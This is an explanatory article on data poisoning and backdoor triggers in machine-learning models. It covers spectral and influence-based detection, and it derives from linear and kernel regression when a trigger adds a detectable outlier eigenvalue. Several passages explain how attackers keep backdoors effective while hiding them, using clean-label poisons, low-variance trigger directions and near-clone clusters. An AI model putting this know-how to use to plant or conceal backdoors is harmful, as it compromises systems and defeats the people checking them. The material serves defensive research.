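# How poisoned training points affect a model's fit, and when that effect can reveal them

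## Poisoned training data and the ways to measure a point's effect on a fit

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Training fits the model to a large set of examples, and an attacker who can add or alter a few of them can change what the model does. Attackers have this opportunity because developers gather much of their data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists chatbots, spam filters and databases of user profiles among the systems that take in outsiders' data directly.

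A *poison* is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. Some poisons lower the model's accuracy or make it misjudge one chosen input. Goldblum and colleagues separate these training-only attacks from backdoors, which also require the attacker to act once the model is in use. A *backdoor* is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. Defenders therefore look for traces in the fit itself, such as how the model's error changes around its trained state or how much individual training points contribute to a given output. Only some backdoors leave such traces, and whether a defender finds them depends largely on which quantity the defender computes.

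### A backdoor from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each. Tran, Li and Mądry planted backdoors in this dataset in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). In a typical case, the attacker takes 500 pictures of aeroplanes, puts a small mark on each (a single pixel, an X or an L), changes their labels to "bird" and adds them to the training set. The number of poisons, m, is then 500, and the *poison fraction* θ, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is just under 1%. Someone unaware of the attack then trains a standard image-recognition network on the full set.

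The resulting networks classified 92% to 93% of clean test images correctly, the same as a network trained on clean data. When the mark was added to test images of the source class, the networks put them in the attacker's target class 89.8% to 99.9% of the time across the eight attacks in the main results. A cleanly trained network did so at most 8% of the time. The attack works because the roughly 500 poisoned images look like aeroplanes but are labelled "bird", and the easiest way for the network to fit them is to use the mark. Using the mark doesn't reduce the network's accuracy on images without it.

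Whether a small set of poisoned points works depends on the training procedure as well as on the points, so the 1% figure is not a threshold. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) trained a different network on CIFAR-10 with θ at 1% and got 89.38% clean accuracy and a 95.38% attack success rate. With θ at 0.1%, the attack still succeeded 77.24% of the time, but success fell to 2.38% when they cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to a third.

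Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the patch attack in *BadNets* (2017) and first tested it on handwritten digits. With a single target class, the backdoored network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, so the model would have passed a check on held-out clean data. The researchers then trained a traffic-sign detector with a backdoor, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

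That photograph is a triggered input. It was never in the training set, so deleting it would not repair the model. A poison affects the model during training, and the finished model may never receive it as an input. People use "backdoor detection" for finding either one, though the two tasks call for different tests. The usual measure of the backdoor itself is the *attack success rate*. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines this as the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class.

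### Changed labels and correct labels

Anyone who looks at the marked aeroplanes can see that they are not birds, which is a weakness for the attacker. Turner and colleagues showed that a defender can easily exploit it. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisons. Among the 300 or so images whose labels disagreed most with the classifier's output, about 20 were poisons. A random selection of the same size would contain fewer than one on average.

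An attacker can avoid the problem by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Researchers call these clean-label or label-consistent poisons, as opposed to dirty-label ones. When Turner and colleagues simply added a trigger to correctly labelled images, only one target class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. The network could already recognise the images from their ordinary content, so it had no reason to rely on the trigger. Their own attack made the images slightly harder to recognise, so that the trigger became useful for classifying them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still generally need a higher poison fraction and reach a lower success rate.

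According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), label checks, influence analysis and clustering can all expose dirty-label poisons, but clean-label poisons are much harder to find. A detector that does well on dirty-label poisons may succeed partly because it picks up wrong labels, which honest annotation mistakes also produce.

### Loss, gradient, Hessian and eigenvalue

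The *loss* measures how badly a model does on an example. It is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and close to zero when that probability is near 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the average loss over the training set small.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Each setting of them is a point on a map, and the average loss is the height of the ground there. The *gradient* is an arrow that points in the steepest uphill direction, and its length is the steepness. Training takes steps in the opposite direction until the ground is level. Suppose it stops at the bottom of a long, narrow valley. The gradient there is zero, but the ground rises sharply on both sides and hardly at all along the valley floor.

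The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. If the height is L = ½(100x² + y²), with x running across the valley and y along it, the Hessian is a two-by-two matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its *eigenvectors* are the directions across and along the valley, and its *eigenvalues* are the curvatures in those directions, 100 and 1. From the minimum, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 across the valley but only 0.005 along it. If the valley ran diagonally across the map, the entries of the matrix would change but the eigenvalues would not.

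A real network has one eigenvalue for every parameter, often many millions, so researchers plot them as a histogram. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) defines the two features they look for. The *bulk* is a mass of eigenvalues that seem to follow a continuous distribution, and an *outlier* is an eigenvalue isolated from the others. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) describes the usual mathematical model, in which a matrix is the sum of a few strong directions and random noise. A strong direction produces an outlier as long as its eigenvalue is large relative to those of the noise. As the noise grows, the bulk spreads until it covers the outlier, although the direction is still present in the matrix.

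Unpoisoned networks also have outlier eigenvalues. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports training runs on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, in which the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes exactly. Papyan traces such outliers to differences between class averages, and finds the same pattern in a network's features, gradients and weights. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) measured an ordinary network with 23.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Eight eigenvalues stood clear of the bulk, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the bulk's median was 0.0134. They estimated these values from 128 images, and the largest varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs. An outlier alone is therefore not a sign of poison. A defender would need to find an extra outlier, or one of unusual size or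 direction, and to do that would need some idea of the clean model's spectrum.

A Hessian also depends on both the model's weights and the data used to compute it. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian spectrum of an OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters, using a public text collection because the researchers did not know the model's training data. The spectrum contains very large negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss on this text curves downward in some directions and the model is not at a local minimum.

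### Four matrices that are easy to confuse

Papers on backdoors refer to the spectra of at least four different matrices, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

The *covariance of learned features* involves no derivatives of the loss. At one of its late layers, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the label from them. For all the training images under one label, the covariance matrix describes how these features vary around their average. An eigenvalue much larger than the rest would mean that the images' features differ mostly along a single line, as happens when the label covers two separate populations. Tran and colleagues call the trace that poisons leave in this matrix a spectral signature. The top eigenvectors of the same matrix computed on the raw clean inputs are their *principal directions*, the directions in which the clean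 data vary most.

The *weight Hessian over all training data* describes the curvature of the total training loss, including the loss on the poisons. An outlier eigenvalue marks a direction in which a small change to the weights quickly worsens the fit to the training set. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) claims that a backdoored model settles in a sharper minimum than a benign one, with a larger top eigenvalue and a larger sum of eigenvalues, because it has to fit two distributions at once. This claim is about overall sharpness and does not require the backdoor to produce a separate new outlier.

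The *weight Hessian over trusted data only* leaves out the poisons' loss, so the poisons can affect it only through the weights they helped to set. An outlier in this matrix marks a direction on which the model's normal behaviour depends. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues that a stealthy backdoor has to lie in the flat directions, since otherwise it would disturb clean predictions. On that argument, the outliers are the wrong place to look for the backdoor. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) offers the sharper-minimum claim as a conjecture, using a Hessian computed on the clean training set. The two positions are compatible, because the top eigenvalue could rise while the backdoor's own directions stay flat. Karim and colleagues are somewhat unclear about which data they mean, since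 their introduction refers to sharpness with respect to the clean distribution but their definition uses the training samples.

For the *input Hessian*, the weights stay fixed and the image varies. The map now has one coordinate per pixel, 784 of them for a 28-by-28 digit. Write the trigger as a shift of strength a along a unit vector v. For a small shift, the loss changes by approximately

a × (slope along v) + ½a² × (curvature along v).

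In a backdoored model, the loss on the true label jumps when the trigger appears, so at least one of these terms has to be large. Where the slope is close to zero, Granziol and Flynn expect a new outlier whose eigenvector resembles the trigger, provided that the trigger does not overlap with the existing outlier directions. They prefer this matrix because the Hessian is a guide only to small changes. A small patch changes an image only slightly, but retraining on poisoned data can move the weights a long way.

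Researchers have made similar claims that backdoors create sharp outliers in several different objects, and citations sometimes confuse these claims. Granziol and Flynn credit Tran and colleagues, and a 2020 paper by Sun and colleagues, with the argument that backdoors introduce sharp outliers in the Hessian spectrum, but Tran and colleagues' claim is about the covariance of features. As a counterexample, Granziol and Flynn cite 2022 work by Hong and colleagues, in which backdoors made by editing the weights by hand had Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. That result concerns the weight Hessian, so it doesn't contradict the claim about feature covariance.

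### What defenders hope to find, and what they hold

Most detection methods make one of two assumptions. Some assume that poisoned points differ from clean data as a group, so that they show up as a cluster or as outliers in the right representation of the data. Others assume that poisoned points have an unusually large influence on a prediction, so that a defender can start from the output the attacker wanted and trace it back to them.

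Responsibility for a fit can be measured in several ways. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training point is the actual change when the model is retrained without it. Measuring this for every point in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs, so in practice people use *influence*, an estimate of how a prediction or loss would change if the point had slightly more or less weight. The *group effect* is the actual change when the model is retrained without a whole set of points. These measures can differ greatly. In one of the attacks by Tran and colleagues, the network gave the attacker's answer on 99.8% of triggered images with either 500 or 250 poisons, but on only 0.8% with none. This is *masking*, in which similar points hide one another's effects because removing some changes little while the rest remain.

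The quantities a defender can compute depend on the data and access the defender has. Tran and colleagues assume a defender who holds the whole suspect training set, trains the model and can put an upper limit on the number of poisons. This defender can compute the feature covariance or either of the first two matrices, and can retrain after deleting the suspects. Karim and colleagues assume a defender who has only the finished model and a small clean set, between 0.1% and 10% of the size of the training data. This defender could not compute the Hessian over the poisoned training set, which the paper uses to measure sharpness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also assume no access to the training data, and give the defender a model and a *trusted set* of examples known to be clean. The defender can then judge a new input by how it relates to the trusted examples, but cannot identify poisons in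 a training set that someone else holds. Computing an input Hessian requires only the model and some labelled inputs.

Influence methods need a prediction to explain. Tran and colleagues remark that these methods do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical test examples. Once someone has caught a bad output, such as a stop sign with a Post-it note being classified as a speed limit, a defender who also holds the training data can use influence methods to ask which examples led to that error.

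## Theory: when a backdoor trigger adds a separate outlier in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a label by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. With squared error as the loss, the best weights have an exact formula, so one can calculate how well a trigger works and what trace it leaves in a Hessian. This is rarely possible for neural networks. Granziol and Flynn built their theory of backdoors on linear regression, and other researchers have studied triggers in linear classifiers from different starting points. The results are consistent once one accounts for how much the clean data already vary along the trigger's direction v.

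### How a trigger gets its weight

Suppose the corner pixel is black in every image in a set of handwritten digits. An attacker turns it on in m training images and changes their labels. Granziol and Flynn treat the pixel as a new feature added to a regression already fitted to the other pixels.

Let e be the list of residuals, meaning each label minus the prediction from the old features alone. Let x be the list of values that the new feature takes, one per image. Split x into the part that some weighted sum of the old features can reproduce and a remainder r. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every old feature, so x·e equals r·e. The best weight w for the new feature is the one that makes the squared length of e − wr as small as possible, which gives

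w = (x·e) / (r·r).

Adding the feature lowers the total squared error by (x·e)²/(r·r).

Now put in some numbers. There are 60,000 images, of which 600 are poisons with the pixel at 1. The labels are −1 and +1, and the old features still point to −1 for each poisoned image although its label now reads +1. Each poison then has a residual of 2. These residuals all have the same sign, so the numerator is 1,200. The pixel is zero everywhere else, and if the old features cannot predict it, the denominator is 600. The weight is 2, exactly enough to move an output from −1 to +1. With 60 poisons the sum is 120/60, which is also 2, so the number of poisons cancels out. At half the brightness the weight doubles and the trigger works just as well. (In practice the old features absorb a little of the error, and the residuals are somewhat below 2.)

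If the pixel also varies among clean images, with a variance of 1, the trigger has almost no effect. The numerator stays near 1,200 because the clean variation is unrelated to the residuals, but the denominator now includes the variation in all 60,000 images and comes to about 60,600. The weight therefore drops to 0.02.

The same algebra explains why clean predictions stay the same. Each old feature's weight changes by w times the weight it would have in a regression that predicts the trigger from the old features. If the old features don't help predict the trigger, their weights don't change, and neither do the outputs on images without the trigger.

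Granziol and Flynn checked the formula on digits with 10% poisons and a one-pixel trigger. It predicted that adding the pixel would lower the mean squared error by 0.850429, and refitting the regression lowered it by 0.850399. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 86.6% on the poisoned training set, but only from 85.5% to 86.0% on clean test digits. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, repeated the comparison with a small square and found that the difference between the predicted and retrained weights was close to noise. These close matches are expected because the formula is an identity of least squares. The experiments confirm that one can treat the trigger as an added feature, but they don't test a claim about backdoors in other models.

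### Curvature around an input

For classifiers, Granziol and Flynn use the input Hessian and start with how much the trigger raises the loss. Suppose a backdoored model with K classes gives the attacker's class a probability of 1 − ε on a triggered image and splits the remaining ε equally among the other classes. The loss on the true label is then log((K − 1)/ε). With 10 classes and an ε of 1%, this is log 900, or about 6.8. The loss on the clean image is close to zero, so the change δL is also about 6.8.

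For a trigger of strength a along v, the expansion from the previous section sets δL equal to a times the slope plus ½a² times the curvature. Granziol and Flynn drop the slope term for adversarially trained models, because adversarial training makes the loss insensitive to small changes in the input. The curvature along v must then be 2δL/a². If v has no overlap with the existing outlier eigenvectors, this curvature must come from a new eigenvalue.

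When the trigger changes |S| pixels by the same amount, a² is |S| times the square of that amount. If each pixel changes by 1, the new eigenvalue is 13.6/4, or 3.4, for four pixels and 0.14 for 100. A larger trigger produces a smaller new eigenvalue because the same rise in loss is spread over a longer distance. If the slope produces this rise instead, the average gradient in each trigger pixel is 1.7 for the small trigger and 0.068 for the large one.

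Granziol and Flynn expect new spikes larger than the existing ones, but their formula doesn't establish this. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix is at least the curvature along any one direction, so under their assumptions the top eigenvalue must be at least 2δL/a². Whether the trigger's own eigenvalue stands out depends on the clean model's eigenvalues, and 0.14 could easily lie below many of them.

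The larger assumption is that the loss is quadratic, with the curvature measured at the clean image holding all the way to the triggered one. The usual classification loss need not behave like this. Suppose a two-class model gives the true label of a clean image a probability of 99%, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. A trigger that moves the log-odds to −6.8 raises the loss by about 6.8. The slope and curvature at the clean image would predict a rise of only 0.75, because the loss is almost flat around a confident correct prediction and climbs in nearly a straight line once the prediction is wrong. A defender who computed the Hessian only at confidently classified images could therefore see little sign of the trigger. However, when Granziol and Flynn traced the loss of a softmax regression (a linear classifier for several classes) on digits, a quadratic fitted its rise along the trigger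 well. In their deep networks, the outlier disappears at poison fractions where the attack still works.

In a linear regression with a single output, the input Hessian is proportional to the weight vector multiplied by its own transpose, so it has exactly one non-zero eigenvalue. Poisoning can lengthen the weight vector and turn it towards v, but it cannot add a second non-zero eigenvalue. A separate outlier can therefore appear in this matrix only when the model has several outputs or is nonlinear.

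### What poisoning does to the weight Hessian

The weight Hessian of a linear regression contains no labels, which is bad for defenders. It is the matrix of products between features, which for centred data is the covariance matrix up to a scale factor. Changing a label from −1 to +1 therefore leaves the Hessian unchanged, and only the trigger pattern can show up in it.

Granziol and Flynn expect that in a targeted attack, even the trigger pattern will not add a new outlier eigenvalue to the covariance. They split the covariance into the spread within each class and the spread between class averages. With k classes, the averages produce up to k outliers. A small share of altered images moves a class average by only that share times the trigger strength, which is tiny compared with the distances between classes. They extend the argument to softmax regression by assuming that the incorrect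 classes share the leftover probability equally. Consistent with this, poisoning a logistic regression on digits raised the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only marginally. It raised the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian much more.

The argument tracks the class averages but leaves out the spread within a class, which accounts for most of the effect. If a share f of a class shifts by a along v, the class average moves by fa, which adds f²a² to the variance along v. The wider spread within the class adds another f(1 − f)a². For f = 1% and a = 4, the first term is 0.0016 and the second is 0.158. Their sum is fa², or 0.16. So the weight Hessian does change, by a²θ, where θ is the poisoned share of all the data. Whether this change is detectable depends on its size relative to the noise of a finite sample.

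### The threshold for an outlier

Suppose the clean features are independent and all have variance 1. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would equal 1. With n training points and p features, sampling error spreads the eigenvalues into a bulk from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed in 2005 that one direction with extra variance produces a separate eigenvalue only if the extra variance exceeds a critical size. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, whom Granziol and Flynn cite on outliers from class averages, later analysed a broad family of such low-rank changes to random matrices. For a trigger that adds a²θ, the condition is

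a²θ > √γ.

Above this threshold, the new eigenvalue is (1 + a²θ)(1 + γ/(a²θ)). Below it, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, and its eigenvector has no overlap with the trigger in the limit of large n and p. Computing the spectrum more precisely would not help, because sampling noise hides the trigger's variance.

Determining whether a trigger can work below the threshold requires its success rate in the same setting, which Granziol and Flynn provide for a deliberately simple model. The features are independent standard normal variables, and the labels, half +1 and half −1, are unrelated to them. The attacker takes a share θ of the data, all from the −1 half, adds av to each point, and relabels it +1. An attack succeeds when the model's output on a new triggered point is above zero, which happens 50% of the time without poisoning. As n and p grow in proportion, this output follows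 a normal distribution, and the paper gives formulas for its mean and variance.

The paper's mean for a regression without a penalty is 2a²θ/(1 + a²θ), but the factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. The poisons all carry the label +1 and are shifted by av, so the average product of features and labels is aθv. Dividing by the total variance along v, 1 + a²θ, gives a weight of aθ/(1 + a²θ) along v. A trigger of strength a therefore shifts the output by a²θ/(1 + a²θ). The published proof writes the new labels as the old ones plus 2 for each poison, then drops the old labels because they balance over the whole dataset. But every poison had the old label −1, so dropping those labels doubles the result.

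The paper's own variance formula supports the smaller mean. The variance is the squared length of the weight vector, and as γ goes to zero it approaches a²θ²/(1 + a²θ)², which is the square of the corrected weight along v. With the published mean, the component along v would be twice as long as the whole vector, which is impossible.

For digits, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, γ is 0.013. The bulk ends at 1.241, and the threshold √γ is 0.114. With 600 poisoned images, θ is 0.01.

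At a = 3, a²θ is 0.09, and there is no outlier. The trigger shifts the output by 0.083 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.118, so about 76% of triggered points get the attacker's label. At a = 4, a²θ is 0.16, the shift is 0.138 and the standard deviation is 0.120. About 88% of triggered points now get the attacker's label, and an eigenvalue appears at 1.254, just past the edge. Its eigenvector has a squared overlap of about 0.46 with the trigger. (The published mean would have given success rates of 92% and 99%.)

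The backdoor's effect grows smoothly with a²θ, but the outlier eigenvalue appears abruptly at a threshold. When θ and γ are small, the average shift is roughly a²θ and the noise in the output is roughly √γ, so the ratio of shift to noise determines both how often the attack succeeds and whether the outlier appears. In this example, the success rate just below the threshold is about 81%. For small γ, an attack cannot succeed more than about 84% of the time without producing an outlier.

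The threshold can also be written in terms of the number of poisons, m, as ma² > √(np). With these digits, up to 762 poisons of strength 3 would stay hidden, but only 428 of strength 4. Four times as much clean data would double both numbers and halve the corresponding poison fractions.

The input Hessian adds little information in this bare model. Its single nonzero eigenvalue is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which rises only from 0.0132 without poisons to 0.0139 at a = 3. The corresponding eigenvector has a squared overlap of about 5% with the trigger. This is well above the 0.13% expected of a random direction in 784 dimensions, but a defender viewing the eigenvector as an image would see mostly noise.

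A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, does not protect the model either. Granziol and Flynn find no consistent relation between the penalty and the attack's success rate, but when γ is near 0.013 and θ is near 0.01, they find that a larger penalty tends to help the attacker. The penalty shrinks the trigger's effect and the noise together, and only the sign of the output matters. With an extremely large penalty, the 76% and 88% in the example would rise to 78% and 91%.

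### What changes when the labels are learnable

The 76% and 88% figures depend on the bare model's clean outputs carrying no information about the label, which isn't true of any useful classifier. Without that information, a small shift in the output is enough to change the prediction for points near the decision threshold. Changing the predictions of a model that has learned something about the label takes a larger shift.

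Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse two classes with different averages and an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ within each class. They assume unlimited training data, a linear classifier fitted by least squares and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. As the poison fraction becomes small and the trigger correspondingly strong, the attack success rate moves from the clean error rate towards a ceiling a little below 100%. How far it moves depends on

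a²θT² / (1 + a²θT²), where T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

(Seddik and Seddik count poisons as a share of one class, which is twice θ when the classes are equally large.) When the variance is 1 in every direction, T is 1 and this equals the corrected factor from the previous calculation. That agreement is an independent reason to drop the 2.

When the classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, and the same trigger is used with a = 4 and θ = 0.01, the least-squares solution has an attack success rate of about 17%, up from 7% with no poisoning. A success rate of 90% would need an a²θ of about 3.1. That is 27 times the threshold in the digits example, and it would put an eigenvalue near 4.2, far above the bulk, which ends at 1.241. So if the clean data vary equally in all directions and the labels are learnable, a linear backdoor that works well is easy to spot. To avoid this, an attacker has to use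 a direction in which the clean data vary less.

### Overlap with the clean data's main directions

Suppose v is a principal direction, and let s be the clean variance along it. Then T² = 1/s, and the factor becomes a²θ/(s + a²θ). A given trigger has less effect when the clean data vary a lot along v, because giving v a large weight would worsen the regression's predictions on clean points.

The table again uses the bare model with random labels. It keeps a = 4, θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.013, and varies only s. All other directions have variance 1.

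| Clean variance along v | Shift in output from the trigger | Triggered points with the attacker's label | Variance along v after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nearly 100% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | nearly 100% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 88% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 55% | 10.16 |

With a clean variance of 10, the trigger is close to useless. The clean data already have an outlier along v, and the poison only enlarges it from 10 to 10.16. A defender would have to know the clean value to within about 1% to notice the change. Granziol and Flynn exclude this case by requiring that the trigger not overlap with existing outliers, though their condition applies to the input Hessian, while the table shows the covariance of the inputs.

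In the low-variance rows, the trigger works almost every time, yet the variance along v remains below the bulk, which runs from 0.785 to 1.241. A small eigenvalue has grown but the largest ones have not changed, so a defender who looks for large outliers would miss the backdoor. Little overlap with the main directions therefore makes a backdoor effective, but doesn't by itself make it visible in this matrix.

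The same holds when the labels are learnable. In the example with 93% clean accuracy, an attack with a 90% success rate needs an a²θ of about 3.1 times s, so the total variance along v is about 4.1 times s. This total stays under the detection threshold of 1 + √γ only if s, the clean variance along v, is below roughly 0.27. Images usually have many directions with variance this low, such as pixels near the border that are nearly always dark.

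A defender with a trusted estimate of the clean covariance could undo the advantage by rescaling every direction to unit variance. In the row with a clean variance of 0.1, the rescaled poison would add 1.6 to a variance of 1 and be well separated from the bulk. If the defender computed the scale from the poisoned data instead, the poison would be hidden again, because the scale would include the added variance.

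T² contains the inverse of Σ, so it is small along high-variance directions, and Seddik and Seddik's formula therefore calls for a stronger trigger there. They mistakenly write that a trigger along such a direction is easier for the attacker because it is already large after rescaling. In their experiments, they represent a stealthy attacker with a trigger along the direction of greatest variance. By their formula, this principal direction needs the strongest trigger, though the trigger may be harder to spot there.

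### Directions that the clean data never use

In the limiting case, the clean data have zero variance along v. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies this case without assuming that the data are normally distributed, using classifiers that make no errors on the training set, including the poisoned points.

Suppose that all clean data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input, as images do if some pixels are always black, and that the trigger is at right angles to that subspace. Adding a multiple of the trigger to a weight vector that classifies the clean data correctly doesn't change any clean output, because clean inputs have no component along the trigger. A suitable multiple flips the outputs for the triggered inputs, so there is a classifier with no training errors on the poisoned data. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough poisoned points,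 any such classifier will with high probability also give the attacker's label to most new triggered inputs.

The number of poisons that suffices depends on the classifier's flexibility, the tolerated failure rate and the desired confidence, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. This agrees with the factor a²θ/(s + a²θ), which equals 1 for any positive θ when s is zero. If s is fixed and positive, a constant number of poisons loses its effect as clean data accumulate. When a corpus barely uses v, however, that number may remain effective until the corpus becomes very large.

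The attacker may not need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. If the input has many more dimensions than the clean data occupy, a random direction lies mostly outside the data's subspace. Manoj and Blum show that a random trigger then works with high probability. The number of input dimensions required grows slightly faster than linearly with the dimension of the clean data, and with the inverse square of the margin, which is the distance a good classifier can keep between the clean points and its decision boundary.

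To describe other kinds of classifier, Manoj and Blum define *memorization capacity* as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier from a given family can label in any way while still agreeing with the true labels on clean data. A linear classifier with an unused direction has some memorization capacity. If the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero, a backdoor attack exists. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the converse, that no attack can meet the attacker's goals if that capacity is zero.

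These results concern whether an attack can exist, not what the spectrum looks like. Manoj and Blum do describe one way to detect poisoning, which doesn't use eigenvalues. Suppose the learner knows the margin that clean data allow and restricts the length of its weight vector accordingly. If the trigger is shorter than the margin and there are enough poisoned points, no permitted weight vector can fit all the training data with that margin, so failure to reach zero loss is a warning. This test requires knowing the clean margin in advance. It also requires clean data that the classifier could fit perfectly, because ordinary annotation mistakes would make the fit fail even without an attacker.

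### Triggers in models that learn features

A linear model's response to a trigger is proportional to the trigger's strength, which limits what a few poisons can do. Seddik and Seddik lift this restriction by adding one squared term to the classifier. The term is the square of the input's component along a direction u, multiplied by a coefficient set in training. The best coefficient is zero without poisons, but poisons make it non-zero, and the squared term then detects the trigger. On a triggered input, the squared term's contribution grows with a⁴θ, while the linear part grows with a²θ.

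With one-hundredth as many poisons, an attacker therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong to keep the same success rate against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the squared term. The variance that the poison adds to the inputs, a²θ, stays the same in the linear case but falls by a factor of 10 with the squared term. A defender who used linear theory to set a threshold for outlier size would therefore set it too high.

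The analysis sets u to the best possible direction for detecting the trigger, which real training only approximates. When Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum overlap. The predicted scaling also closely matched their fitted models for digits, clothing and photographs, but they drew the training points from normal distributions with the same averages and covariances as the images, so the match shows little about the effect of the images' other structure. A separate test with small networks trained on the datasets themselves was also consistent with the theory, with feature-learning networks needing weaker triggers at every poison fraction.

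The squared term changes how strong a trigger must be, but the trigger remains a fixed shift in one direction. Granziol finds that in regressions with nonlinear kernels, which compare inputs by similarity, a poison can keep its full effect on the output for a given input while the curvature around that input shrinks towards zero.

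## Theory: effective poisons with little local curvature in kernel regression

Kernel regression gives a new input x a score f(x), which is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and each training input. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights b by solving (K + ρI)b = y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, y is the list of labels and ρ is the total ridge penalty. Each training point's label therefore equals its score plus ρ times its weight, so a larger ρ allows larger gaps between scores and labels. Granziol works mainly with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−r²/2h²) for two inputs at distance r. The *length scale* h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, from 1 for identical inputs to 0.61 at a distance of h and 0.011 at 3h.

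Kernel regression is linked to neural networks through their gradients. For each input, the gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights is a list of numbers, and the inner product of two inputs' gradients is a kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Hayase and Oh (2022) explain in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* that if the network is infinitely wide, this kernel stays fixed during training, and training on squared error gives the same model as kernel regression. The match is exact only in that limit, although Granziol calls kernel ridge regression an exact model of wide networks. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, and Hayase and Oh found that the infinite-width kernel was a poorer guide to a trained image network than a kernel computed from that network's own weights. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) also accept in *Beyond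 ReLU* that the kernel limit misses some of what networks do.

### The gain from a cluster of poisons

Suppose an attacker adds m poisons with label 1, all so similar that the model treats them as copies of one input ζ, and suppose the clean data alone would give a score of 0 there. The copies are interchangeable, so they all get the same coefficient b. The score at the cluster is kmb, where k is the kernel's value at the cluster (1 for a Gaussian kernel). Each poison's equation is therefore 1 = kmb + ρb, and the m coefficients add up to

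S(m) = m/(ρ + km).

Granziol calls this the gain. When k and ρ are both 1, the gain is 0.5 for one poison, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. It grows in proportion to m while km is much smaller than ρ, then levels off at 1/k.

A triggered test input x₀ will usually lie near the cluster, not exactly on it. The poisons shift its score by S(m) × k(x₀, ζ), and they give the score a slope of S(m) times the slope of the kernel. If the loss is ½(f − y)², the input Hessian at x₀ is the sum of two terms. One is the slope multiplied by its own transpose. The other is the residual, f − y, times the matrix of second derivatives of f. Granziol's law concerns the first term, whose only non-zero eigenvalue is the squared length of the slope. The gain appears squared in this eigenvalue and also in the squared shift, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

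leading curvature = R × (shift)², where R = |∇k(x₀, ζ)|² / k(x₀, ζ)².

At a given x₀, a shift one tenth as large produces one hundredth of the curvature. Granziol infers that as an attacker adds poisons, the backdoor can start to work before its curvature exceeds the clean model's background curvature.

### The near-clone regime

The slope of a Gaussian kernel at distance r from its centre is r/h² times its value there, so R is r²/h⁴. When r is small beside h, the kernel's value is about 1 − r²/2h², so the shift stays close to S(m), while the curvature falls towards zero with r². The score peaks over the cluster, and an input near the peak has a high score but a slope close to zero. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. A linear kernel has the same slope everywhere, so linear models have no such regime.

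With h = 1 and a shift of 0.9, the law gives a curvature of 0.81 at r = 1 and 0.0081 at r = 0.1. A real cluster could not produce the same shift at both values of r, because poisons labelled 1 can shift the score by at most 0.61 at r = 1. The table instead holds the poisons fixed, with S(m) = 0.9.

| Distance r from the cluster (h = 1) | Shift in the score | Leading curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
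| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.0080 |
| 0.3 | 0.860 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |

### How much the proof covers

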